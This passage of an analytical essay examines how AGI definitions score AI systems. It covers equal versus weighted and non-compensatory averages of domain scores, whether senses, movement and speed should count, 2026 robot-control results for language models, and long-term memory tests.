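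The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, compared Astra with this and many older proposals. They include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. The society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test either. The results it collected for Astra are themselves jagged:

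| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working in a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating office work | 41.4% |

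Many of the proposed tests have no direct result for Astra. For the imitation game, for example, the society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. This is reasonable for an ability that a newer model is unlikely to have lost, but the society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Its example is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated a proposed proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society wrote.

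ARC Prize, whose benchmark prompted much of the excitement, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In an interview with ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence. In the AGI definition, the ability closest to what ARC-AGI-3's games test is adaptation, which is worth one point.

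Brockman and Huang could still be right under another definition. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, their claim would require Astra to have gained all 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, including the ten for memory storage, and the evidence on vision alone makes that unlikely. An independent grader could settle most of the question by running the published tasks on Astra. Only four of the 100 points depend on the private Raven puzzles, which an outsider could not use.

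## Combining the domains into one number

GPT-4's 27% and GPT-5's 57% are sums of ten domain scores, which is equivalent to averaging ten percentages. The method is compensatory, meaning that a point gained in mathematics offsets a point lost in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues weight every domain equally to prioritize breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

Adding up the domain scores fits poorly with how "A Definition of AGI" describes intelligence. The paper compares a mind to a high-performance engine, with overall intelligence as its horsepower, and says that a mind is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". It describes several parts of today's AI as highly defective, which severely limits the horsepower however good the other parts are. If so, a higher mathematics score should not make up for missing memory, but in a sum it does.

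Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total "could be misleading". They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage, and so has a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They therefore recommend reporting the whole cognitive profile as well as the total.

A system with full marks in all ten domains scores 100 whichever average the evaluator uses, so the choice of average does not affect when a system meets this definition of AGI. The dispute is about what "57% of the way" could mean for systems that have not met it.

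### Averages that allow less compensation

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes an average that falls when the domain scores are uneven. The argument is that human abilities depend on one another, so a person with poor working memory also tends to reason less well. The parts of complex engineered systems often depend on one another too, and decision theorists have long studied choices in which strength on one criterion cannot make up for weakness on another.

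The dependence between abilities gives only limited support for an average that penalizes low scores more heavily. If poor working memory makes a system reason badly, its reasoning score is already lower, so an extra deduction for the low memory score counts the same weakness twice. The argument is strongest for a weakness that doesn't lower the other nine scores. Memory storage is probably the clearest case, because most of the other tests fit into a single session.

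Fourati's measure starts from the power mean. For ten domain scores s₁ to s₁₀ and an exponent p, the formula is:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula has no value at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p heads towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Two invented systems with only two domains each show the effect:

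| p | Name | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 50 | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 50 | 18 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 50 | 10 |

Fourati considers both ends of this range unsatisfactory. The arithmetic mean can hide a missing ability, while the minimum changes only when the weakest domain improves. In the published scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have zero for storage, so by the minimum GPT-5 would be no more capable than GPT-4. It plainly is more capable, so a strict bottleneck cannot be right for most uses of these systems.

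Instead of picking one value of p, Fourati averages the power mean over every value from −1 to 1. On a graph of M(p) against p, this is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range, hence the name AUC. These are the results that Fourati reports, using the early profile in which GPT-5 scored 58%:

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
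| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

On this measure GPT-5 is less than a quarter of the way to AGI, although it scores more than three times as high as GPT-4. The result depends largely on the range of p. For GPT-5's final profile, the power mean averages about 45 when p is between 0 and 1, and little more than 1 when p is between −1 and 0. The AUC is the average of those two figures, or 23. If Fourati had chosen the range from 0 to 1, which also runs from full compensation to much less compensation, GPT-5 would have scored about 45.

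### What to do with a zero

GPT-5's final domain scores, as percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57 and their minimum is 0. The geometric mean is also 0, because the zero for memory storage makes the product of all ten scores zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces any zero with a tiny positive number, called a floor, which one can think of as the smallest competence a test could detect.

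The geometric mean depends heavily on the size of the floor. GPT-5's is about 10 with a floor of 0.000001, 15 with a floor of 0.0001 and 39 with a floor of 1. It drops by about a fifth each time the floor becomes ten times smaller, so it approaches zero as the floor does. Fourati gives the floor as 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the reported geometric mean of 16 requires a floor of 0.0001. The calculation probably used scores between 0 and 1 and converted the result to a percentage afterwards, as in the paper's appendix. The AUC is less sensitive to the floor, but it still rises from about 23 to 36 if the floor is 1 instead of 0.0001.

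Test results can't settle which floor is right, because a system that scores zero might have no ability at all or might have just missed its first point. The geometric mean is extremely sensitive to differences in this range, but the scheme gives all these systems the same score of zero.

A small gain in storage would change these averages far more than a large gain anywhere else. The table compares GPT-5 with two hypothetical versions of it and with the system Hendrycks and colleagues warn about, which scores full marks in nine domains and zero in storage. The calculations use a floor of 0.0001.

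| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, final scores | 57 | 15 | 23 |
| GPT-5 with 10 for storage | 58 | 49 | 48 |
| GPT-5 with 30 for storage | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| 100 in nine domains, 0 for storage | 90 | 25 | 38 |

Fourati also raises storage to 30, as a guess at what a "GPT-6" might look like, and takes the large jump in the combined score to suggest that modest improvements in the weakest abilities bring disproportionate gains in coherence. But the jump comes from the formula, and would be just as large if storage turned out to be useless for everything else the system does. A system would also score 30 for verbatim memory alone, by recalling things like an address, a shopping list and a simple page layout from an earlier session. That would be a real advance, but it is hard to believe it would more than double the system's general intelligence.

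The result in the last row is harder to defend. On both of the stricter averages, a system that matches a highly proficient adult in everything except storage ranks below a GPT-5 with a single point for storage. This order might be right for a job that depends on months of accumulated experience, but it is surely wrong for most other work.

The stricter averages also depend on how the taxonomy divides abilities into domains. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept storage and retrieval together, as CHC theory did before 2018, GPT-5 would have had nine domain scores, with a single 20 replacing its 0 for storage and 40 for retrieval. Its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57 to 61, and its geometric mean from 15 to 54.

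Drawing finer boundaries has the opposite effect. In an appendix, Fourati also applies the geometric mean inside each domain. GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70 to 19 because it failed the card-sorting test of adaptation, which is worth one of the domain's ten points. Its hearing score drops from 60 to about 1. Fourati concludes that the published domain scores are inflated and that even 24% is optimistic. It is equally reasonable to conclude that the method is too harsh to use within domains. By the same calculation, a person who passed nine of the ten speed tests and narrowly failed the tenth would get 25 out of 100 for speed.

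### Does agreement with other benchmarks help?

Fourati checks the AUC against two separate benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, the series of coloured-grid puzzles, GPT-5 scored about 10% at its "high" setting and about 18% in its Pro version. Both scores are much closer to its AUC of 24 than to its sum of 58. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, Fourati gives GPT-4's score as about 6%, which is close to its AUC of 7 and far from its sum of 27. Fourati takes these results as evidence that the AUC captures how well a system's abilities work together.

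The BIG-Bench figure does not support this. It belongs to GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 in the AGI definition, and it is not a plain average. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) also aims to keep a few strong results from hiding failures elsewhere, so it reports a harmonic mean, after adding 1 to every score to deal with zeros. Two averages that both fall steeply when some scores are low will tend to give low numbers. The plain average of GPT-4o's 23 results is about 23%, not far from GPT-4's plain average of 27%. When the averages are of the same kind, the sum agrees with the benchmark about as well as the AUC does. The floor matters here too, because GPT-4o scored zero on two tasks. With Fourati's floor of 0.0001, its harmonic mean would be practically zero instead of 6%.

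The comparison with ARC-AGI-2 has different problems. A percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are in different units, and the puzzle score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. Any formula that gave GPT-5 a low number would have passed this check. The geometric mean of 16 matches the two puzzle scores better than the AUC does, since it falls between them. ARC-AGI-2 also tests a narrow range of abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues place ARC-AGI under reasoning, one of ten domains.

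Later results show that a high ARC-AGI-2 score does not imply a high AUC. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry that year solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% the year before. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built systems that work within a budget of $50 for 120 tasks. Such a program does not need to transcribe speech, know any history or remember earlier conversations. Among general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 had already reached 85%. If it had no memory storage, its AUC could not have been above 38, even with full marks for everything else.

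Fourati's second example also suggests that the AUC does not generally track ARC-AGI-2 scores. It combines 17 published benchmark results, including ARC-AGI-2, for each of four models. Gemini 3 Pro has an AUC of 67% but solved only 31% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a larger gap than one would expect if the AUC tracked ARC-AGI-2. This AUC is not comparable with GPT-5's 24% because it covers a different set of tests, none of which measures memory between sessions.

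The 17 benchmarks also show that a stricter average can heavily penalize a system for a low score on a hard test, even when the underlying ability is strong. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on AIME 2025, a demanding mathematics competition, and 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of even harder competition problems. Its plain average over the 17 tests is 58, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 57, but its harmonic mean is 11, well behind Claude's 17. The MathArena Apex score is the main reason for GPT-5.1's low harmonic mean, although mathematics is not its weak point. A low score indicates a weak ability only if all the tests are about equally demanding, which percentage scores do not guarantee.

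Some of the low scores on BIG-Bench Extra Hard probably have a similar cause. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, answered a larger share of all questions correctly than any general-purpose model. By harmonic mean it came behind two of them, because it scored zero or close to zero on a few tasks. BIG-Bench Extra Hard reports that in most cases where a model did worse than random guessing, the model had not solved the problem within the length of answer it could manage, and its output then degenerated until no final answer could be found in it. This is a real failure, but it may reflect difficulty with long outputs more than with the kind of reasoning that each task is meant to test.

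A better check would be to give many AI systems long tasks that need several abilities at once, and see which way of averaging their domain scores best predicts their performance. Similarly, engineers measure horsepower by running the engine, not by averaging the quality of its parts. The best way to average the scores would probably vary with the task. A system with a long context window but no lasting memory can fix a bug in an afternoon, but it would struggle to manage a client's account for a year.

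The best argument for following the advice to publish the profile is that an average can make several different states look identical, even when a later decision depends on the difference, as Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A system that scored 57 in every domain would have the same total as GPT-5, but it would be much worse at mathematics and a much better choice for looking after the client.

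### Giving some domains more weight

An evaluator can also keep the sum and change the weights. In October 2025, soon after the AGI definition appeared, Reynolds objected in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weighting is not neutral, because it makes a strong claim that all ten abilities matter equally. For example, equal weights penalize slowness as much as an inability to retain anything, even though a slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, while a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience.

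Reynolds would weight each domain by its centrality, meaning how much the other abilities depend on it. The ideal way to find out would be to damage one ability at a time and measure what happened to the rest, which is unethical in people and difficult with a model that outsiders cannot open up. As a stopgap, Reynolds combines two sources:

weight = λ × (share of g-loadings) + (1 − λ) × (share of structural importance)

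A g-loading is the strength of an ability's link with the general factor in studies of people. Structural importance is a judgement about which abilities make others possible. Reynolds sets λ between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human data count for more than the judgement, and offers a set of weights as an illustration. Applying them to the published profiles gives these totals:

| Domain | Weight | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
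|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 14 | 0 | 9.8 |
| General knowledge | 13 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Mathematics | 13 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| Reading and writing | 12 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Working memory | 12 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Visual processing | 8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Speed | 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
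| **Total** | **100** | **29.8** | **63.9** |

GPT-5's score rises from 57 with equal weights to 64, and GPT-4's from 27 to 30. The main reason is that GPT-5's four strongest domains now carry 52% of the weight instead of 40%. The lower weight for storage also helps. If storage had kept its 10% and the other weights had shrunk in proportion, GPT-5 would have scored 62.

This is a problem for Reynolds, whose main example of what equal weighting gets wrong is a system with no storage. Reynolds describes storage as upstream of other abilities and "structurally central", but gives it a weight of 7%, one point more than speed. A system with no storage and full marks in the other nine domains would score 93, up from 90 under equal weighting. To bring GPT-5's score back down to 57, storage would need a weight of about 17%, more than any domain has in the illustration.

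The problem probably comes from the g-loadings. Like factor analysis in general, they reflect only differences between people, so they provide very little information about a mind that stores nothing. A weighted sum also has to use the same relative weights for memory and speed at every score, and weights that are sensible for scores of 80 and 90 may be badly wrong for scores of 0 and 10.

Reynolds recommends publishing both totals and treating a large gap between them as a warning. A gap of more than ten points would indicate a jagged profile in which centrality matters, and a gap of less than five would mean that equal weighting had done no real harm. GPT-4's gap is only three points, although it scored zero in four domains. GPT-5's gap is seven points, between the two thresholds, and the weighting moves its score in the wrong direction, making a model with no storage look closer to AGI.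 Reynolds's sample report shows a range of 52–61% beside an equal-weight score of 58%, but the illustrative weights put GPT-5 above that range.

Equal weights are still a choice, and it helps to see how much another reasonable choice would change the total. If laboratories ran the damage experiments on AI systems and found that storage supports many other abilities, storage would get more weight, and Reynolds includes a version of the formula for such results. But no fixed weights can make a sum measure the weakest part. Reynolds seems to recognise this elsewhere, and uses a geometric mean to combine a separate set of tests of whether abilities last.

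### Requiring a pass in every domain

The simplest non-compensatory rule doesn't average the scores, but requires the system to be good enough in every domain. Aguilera Briones reads the AGI definition this way and calls the requirement "psychometric parity". A system has to match the well-educated adult in every domain, so a jagged profile fails. This rules out the common argument that current systems are already AGI because they outperform educated adults on many tasks. GPT-5's zero for storage is enough to disqualify it.

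Defenders of the argument can reply that the bar is now so high that no system would meet it soon, however useful it was. Aguilera Briones considers this a legitimate reason to choose a different definition, as long as supporters argue for it openly. On this view, the reply does not justify the original claim, which uses the educated adult as its standard without accepting everything the standard involves.

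Requiring a score above the human median in all ten domains would be a high bar for people too. Half of people would pass in any one domain, but if the ten abilities were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would pass in all of them. Real abilities are positively correlated, so the proportion must be higher. If every pair correlated at 0.5, it would be the 1 in 11 mentioned earlier.

One can derive that figure by splitting each of a person's ten scores into a shared part and a separate part. With correlations of 0.5, the two parts vary equally, and both average zero. The person is above the median in every domain if all ten separate parts are greater than minus the shared part. The ten separate parts and minus the shared part are 11 independent draws from the same bell curve, so the chance that minus the shared part is the lowest is 1 in 11. With weaker correlations of 0.3, the chance of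 being above the median in every domain falls to about 1 in 27.

A rule that ten out of eleven people would fail is a strange test of human-level intelligence. It is a reasonable test of something else, namely whether a system could stand in for a typical person at any mental task at all. Setting the bar lower gives a very different picture:

| Bar in all ten domains | People who pass if abilities are independent | People who pass if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
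|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.1% | 9% |
| 16th percentile | 18% | 46% |
| 5th percentile | 60% | 75% |

With the bar at the 5th percentile, most people pass, but a system that retains nothing overnight would still fail, because very few adults retain so little. This bar fits the engine analogy better than any of the averages do, because it detects a missing or broken part without penalising ordinary unevenness, which people have too. It also needs no floor, since a system at the bottom of the human range fails whether its true ability is zero or slightly above zero.

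Such a rule still depends on how many domains the taxonomy has, because each extra domain is another chance to fail. Measurement errors also add up. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten tests, with independent errors, would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. A pass or fail result also doesn't show progress, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would again look the same. An evaluator could get round this by publishing all ten percentiles with their margins of error and marking any below the 5th. Hendrycks and colleagues would have to test a human sample before they could do this for their own scheme.

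## Whether perception, movement and speed belong in the definition

A system that handles only text fails any rule that requires a pass in every domain of the AGI definition, because two of the ten domains are vision and hearing. A system that cannot pick up a cup could still pass, because Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and almost all movement. The other schemes draw the line in different places:

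| | CHC theory | AGI definition | Google DeepMind | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and hearing | Two broad abilities | Two domains, plus most of working memory | Parts of perception | A scale for vision, none for hearing |
| Touch, smell, bodily position | Three tentative abilities | Left out | Touch and smell named but not broken down | No scale |
| Movement | Two tentative psychomotor abilities | Left out, except moving a pointer | Motor control, under generation | Scales for manipulation and robotic intelligence |
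| Speed | Two abilities, besides psychomotor speed | One domain | Measured across all faculties | No scale |

Hendrycks and colleagues treat motor skill and touch as matters of actuators and sensors, but two of their items fit this reasoning badly. Three points of the score depend on the system's voice, including whether it sounds natural and replies without long delays, and a speech synthesiser is an actuator in much the same way as a robot hand. Another point is awarded for moving a mouse pointer, for example to close browser tabs one by one, which they relate to the CHC ability "movement time". They allow a virtual mouse because they do not assume that an AGI has a body. In practice, they separate what a system can do through a computer from what it would need a robot to do, a distinction that is convenient for testing software but does not separate mind from body.

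Burnell and colleagues define generation as carrying out an action, so it includes motor control as well as writing and speaking. They assign the choice of action to reasoning and planning. They say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each extra one probably helps. For example, touch, smell and a sense of temperature could be useful for cooking, but their importance for intelligence in general is unclear. Because they count text as a separate sense, a language model's trouble with spelling counts as a flaw in perception, similar to poor eyesight.

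Burnell and colleagues do not specify how much motor control counts within the generation faculty. A language model without a body might write and speak better than most people but be unable to pick up an object. It could still score above the human median for generation if an evaluator averaged the abilities within the faculty, but it would fail if every ability had to reach the median. Failing would rule out human generality, because Burnell and colleagues think a system must not fall behind people in even one faculty.

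### The totals with and without the senses

The published domain scores show how much these choices matter for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The last row adds an eleventh domain for movement, with an assumed score of zero for both systems.

| What counts | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten domains | 100 | 27% | 57% |
| Without vision and hearing | 80 | 34% | 59% |
| Also without non-text working memory | 72 | 38% | 63% |
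| Without speed only | 90 | 27% | 60% |
| Without any of these | 62 | 39% | 68% |
| All ten, plus movement | 110 | 25% | 52% |

Leaving out vision and hearing barely changes GPT-5's percentage score, because it earned half of those 20 points, close to its average elsewhere. Leaving out the eight points for remembering sounds and images matters more, since GPT-5 earned only two of them. When all 28 points are left out, GPT-4 gains more than GPT-5 because it earned none of them. The gap between the two systems shrinks from 30 percentage points to 25, so most of the measured progress does not depend on the addition of image and sound abilities.

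The senses matter much more for the top of the scale. A text-only system would lose 28 points for vision, hearing and non-text working memory, and two more for the picture version of the Raven puzzles. It could score at most 70%, and a few smaller items would lower that limit further.

### People who cannot see, hear or move

The obvious objection is that blind, deaf and paralysed people are generally intelligent, yet they would lose points under the AGI definition. A blind person would lose ten points for visual processing, four for visual working memory, two for the picture puzzles and one for a task that combines a visual stream with a spoken one, leaving 83 at most. By a similar count, someone deaf from birth who communicates in sign language could get 87 at most. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who in his last years selected words with a muscle in his cheek, would have failed most of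 the timed tests of speed and fluency, which carry 16 points.

Anyone would still consider these people generally intelligent at a score of 83% or 87%, so a full score in the sensory domains cannot be necessary for general intelligence, at least in people. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they define AGI as matching the range of a typical well-educated adult, who can see and hear. This reply is consistent, but it makes AGI a matter of human-like breadth and leaves open whether a system is intelligent in some more basic sense.

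The objection is also weaker when applied to machines. A blind person still has touch, hearing and a sense of where their body is, and can learn the shape of a room by walking around it. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language largely through words her teacher spelled into her hand, and earned a university degree. Her case is probably the best evidence that one narrow channel of input can be enough. But she could also hold the things the words referred to, which a text-only model cannot do.

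A fairer test would let the system show an ability through whichever sense it has. Hendrycks and colleagues do something similar for induction, splitting the marks equally between verbal and visual puzzles so as not to favour either. An evaluator could do the same for spatial reasoning. The definition uses only pictures to test whether a system can tell that two objects have the same shape when one has been rotated, but many blind people can do this with blocks by touch.

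The objection is stronger for movement, because most people can easily imagine a mind that thinks well but cannot act on the world directly. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026) concluded that the evidence was clear that AI does. This conclusion is plausible only if the standard excludes physical skill, since language models at that time were very poor at controlling robots.

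### Adding a camera or a body

Another argument for leaving out senses and movement is that engineers can add them later. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, points out that AI agents can already be given almost any digital tool, and suggests the same may soon be true of any robot, or any device with an internet connection. On this view, a robot arm is another tool for a model to use, so lacking one today is not a deficiency in the model.

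This is right about the hardware, since a camera costs little and unplugging it does not make a model less intelligent. But a system with a camera still has to work out what the image shows. GPT-5 could take in pictures but earned only four of the ten points for visual processing. The visual tests mostly measure interpretation, so they belong in a definition of mental ability.

The same reasoning applies to movement, which is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues. Actuators determine how strong a robot's fingers are, but closing them around a wet plate also requires deciding how to move them, which in people is mostly the brain's job. An evaluator can separate control from strength by giving several models the same body, so that differences in their performance cannot come from the actuators.

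There is less reason to require each sense separately, since one can sometimes substitute for another. The designer of a set of challenges for humanoid robots told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone, after training on more video demonstrations. To find out whether a system can use a key, a tester should score whether the lock opens, regardless of which sensors the engineer chose.

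### How well language models control robots

Until recently, connecting a language model to a robot achieved little. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic connected models to a four-legged robot, a robot arm and a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints themselves. None ever got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. On kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, the best model succeeded in 5.5% of attempts when it steered the simulated arm directly.

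The models did much better when a separate, pretrained controller handled the physics. They could then guide the four-legged robot through simple spaces with commands such as "forward" or "turn". Berman and colleagues found that the score depended as much on the robot and the control method as on the model, which is a more severe form of the harness problem.

Four months later, the results were much better. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control the same type of humanoid, a Unitree G1, in simulation. The robot has three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and the models operate it through software for coding agents. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes, from which it may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting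 and layout.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. With partial credit, the three scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. They all had the same body, so the differences must come from how they used it.

The results vary greatly between tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Walking to a goal | Every model reached it in every episode |
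| Toy piano, abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor | Astra succeeded in all 30 episodes |
| Loading a dishwasher | All models together got five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes |
| Loading a washing machine | No model finished with a single item inside |

If every walk to the goal counts as a success, Astra got 40 of its 61 successes from four tasks. It got the other 21, out of a possible 50, from five tasks that included making a winning chess move, watering plants and putting a box on a shelf. It had no successes with the laundry. A single score for movement would therefore hide a profile as uneven as the one the AGI definition was meant to reveal.

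An evaluator would also struggle to turn 61 into a percentile, because the result depends on how people do the chores. If they used their own hands, nearly all of them would beat every model at laundry. If they operated the same simulated robot by writing code, most would probably do worse than Astra. Burnell and colleagues want the person and the machine to have the same tools, which supports the second comparison, but the first is closer to what people usually mean by human ability.

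Tests on real machines show similar progress from a lower starting point. In *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports that the robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, the second of which was a task that models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts.

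Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general language models held the top two places in its index of robot control in November, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. But most tasks on real robots were still unsolved, and the robots were slow.

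### Does reasoning about space need a body?

The most direct reason to include movement is that many human tasks require it. In its 2026 work on occupations, the OECD finds that some are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics, machine vision and AI with a body. Hendrycks and colleagues can set this aside because they do not try to measure economic value, and they count physical tasks only towards "Replacement AI". Burnell and colleagues cannot set it aside as easily, because they list a faculty on the grounds that a system without it would be unable to do some things that most people can do. Movement meets that test, since a system without it could not carry a box to a shelf.

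A deeper argument is that a mind without a body cannot properly understand the physical world. In Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), roboticists argue that language models still lack something profound, although their fluency passes Turing's test by many measures. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) claims more specifically that language models excel at advanced mathematics and programming but lack an embodied understanding of the physical world. Its evidence includes an earlier benchmark, PARTNR, in which models acting as robots coordinated poorly with a partner, lost track of tasks and did not recover from errors.

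Recent models do not fit well with the view that understanding space requires a body, which predicts that a model trained without one will stay bad at robotics until it gets one. Williams, in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026), describes how the first GPT-6 Astra stood out at launch for its three-dimensional designs, such as a car transmission, which led people to wonder whether it could also control robots. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, and by the fifth attempt the painting was remarkably good. The model seems to have had spatial skill on a computer before it could control a robot.

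The evidence is not conclusive. People with bodies made the text, images and video that these models learn from, so the models may have picked up some of what people learn through their bodies. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rankings for building 3D scenes and controlling a robot arm also differ. GPT-6.2 Astra leads both tests, but Claude Fable 5.2 is second at building scenes and third at controlling the arm. Three models are too few to establish how closely the two skills are related.

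The opposite view is that language models have little to offer robotics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said that language is "not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way", according to *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, a forum post that reproduces an article by Samuel Greengard. If Brooks were right, no other domain could stand in for movement, and leaving it out of the definition would be a serious omission. The November results count against the strong form of this claim, but today's models also interpret images and write code, so their success does not show that language alone was enough.

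Some tests with robots reveal weaknesses that have little to do with moving joints. In one of Anthropic's tasks, the model guides a four-legged robot along coloured markers to a goal. The markers then disappear, and the model must return the robot to the start from memory. In another, it must find a way round invisible walls. A pretrained controller does the walking, so failures usually come from memory or planning. Berman and colleagues found that models still failed at tasks that required stable spatial memory, knowing where the robot was, or a long plan made without feedback.

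The AGI definition tests spatial navigation memory with questions about videos, worth one point. Walking through a space and finding the way back is probably a better test of the same ability, because an early error affects the rest of the route. An evaluator could include such tasks in a simulation that handles the walking, without making fine motor control a condition of general intelligence. This seems a better compromise than leaving out embodied tasks altogether.

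### Speed

Berman and colleagues had to pause their simulation while the models generated each command. A controller needs to send about 83 commands a second to keep a legged robot balanced in real time. Models that answered without reasoning took two and a half to five seconds per command, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Without the pause, the models would have failed many of the direct-control tests simply because they reacted too slowly.

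Burnell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, which has to identify a hazard in time to avoid it, supports the view that speed is part of ability, at least for some tasks. They accept that speed is partly cognitive, since a better strategy solves a problem faster, but they leave it off their list of faculties because it also depends on hardware.

The speed tests in the AGI definition are open to this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measuring reading speed by timing how long a system takes to start answering a 100,000-token prompt. Moving the same model to faster chips would shorten this time, and could earn the system points without changing how it thinks. Human speed also depends on hardware, namely nerves and muscles, but a person cannot switch to faster ones.

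CHC theory includes speed because people differ in it, and because those who are fast on simple tasks tend to do somewhat better on other tests. In AI systems, slower responses may instead go with better performance, since a model often gives better answers when it spends longer reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games at its maximum reasoning setting than at its low one. Testing every domain at one setting therefore forces a trade-off between speed and reasoning scores, while changing the setting between domains produces a profile that doesn't quite match how anyone uses the system.

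Time limits also affect parts of the score outside the speed domain. The six fluency points usually depend on what a system produces in 60 seconds, and one voice point requires a conversation without long delays. With the speed domain included, 17 of the 100 points depend directly on being fast, which is more than Hendrycks and colleagues give to reasoning.

Setting a deadline for each task would avoid most of these problems. A robot about to fall has a fraction of a second to react, a person in conversation will wait a moment, and someone who needs a software bug fixed may not mind waiting ten minutes. A system would get credit for meeting the deadline but no extra credit for being faster. It could also meet a deadline by preparing in advance. In Anthropic's tests, several models wrote short programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, and these programs reacted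 far faster than the models themselves could. People do something similar when they practise a movement until they no longer have to think about it.

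## Long-term memory storage and continual learning

People retain some of a skill for days after practising it, but according to Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 kept nothing comparable between sessions. Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero in their evaluation. They define the domain as stably acquiring and storing new information from recent experience, but also describe it as the capability to continually learn. Much of the disagreement about the zero comes from the difference between storing information and learning continually, since a system might remember every phone number it is given without ever getting better at its job.

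### The nine tests

The domain's ten points are divided among nine tests in three parts. Associative memory links previously unrelated things, such as a face and a name. Meaningful memory keeps the gist of a story or an event, while verbatim memory keeps the exact words or layout.

| Part | Test, with points | Example | Experience in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Linking text, sounds and images, 2 | Put names to several voices and faces | 48 hours' worth |
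| | Keeping to preferences, 1 | Use the Oxford comma without a reminder | A week's worth |
| | Following a taught procedure, 1 | Encrypt a message with a named cipher | 48 hours' worth |
| Meaningful | Stories, 1 | Explain the conflicts in a 3,000-word story | 48 hours' worth |
| | Films, 1 | Explain a character's motives | 48 hours' worth |
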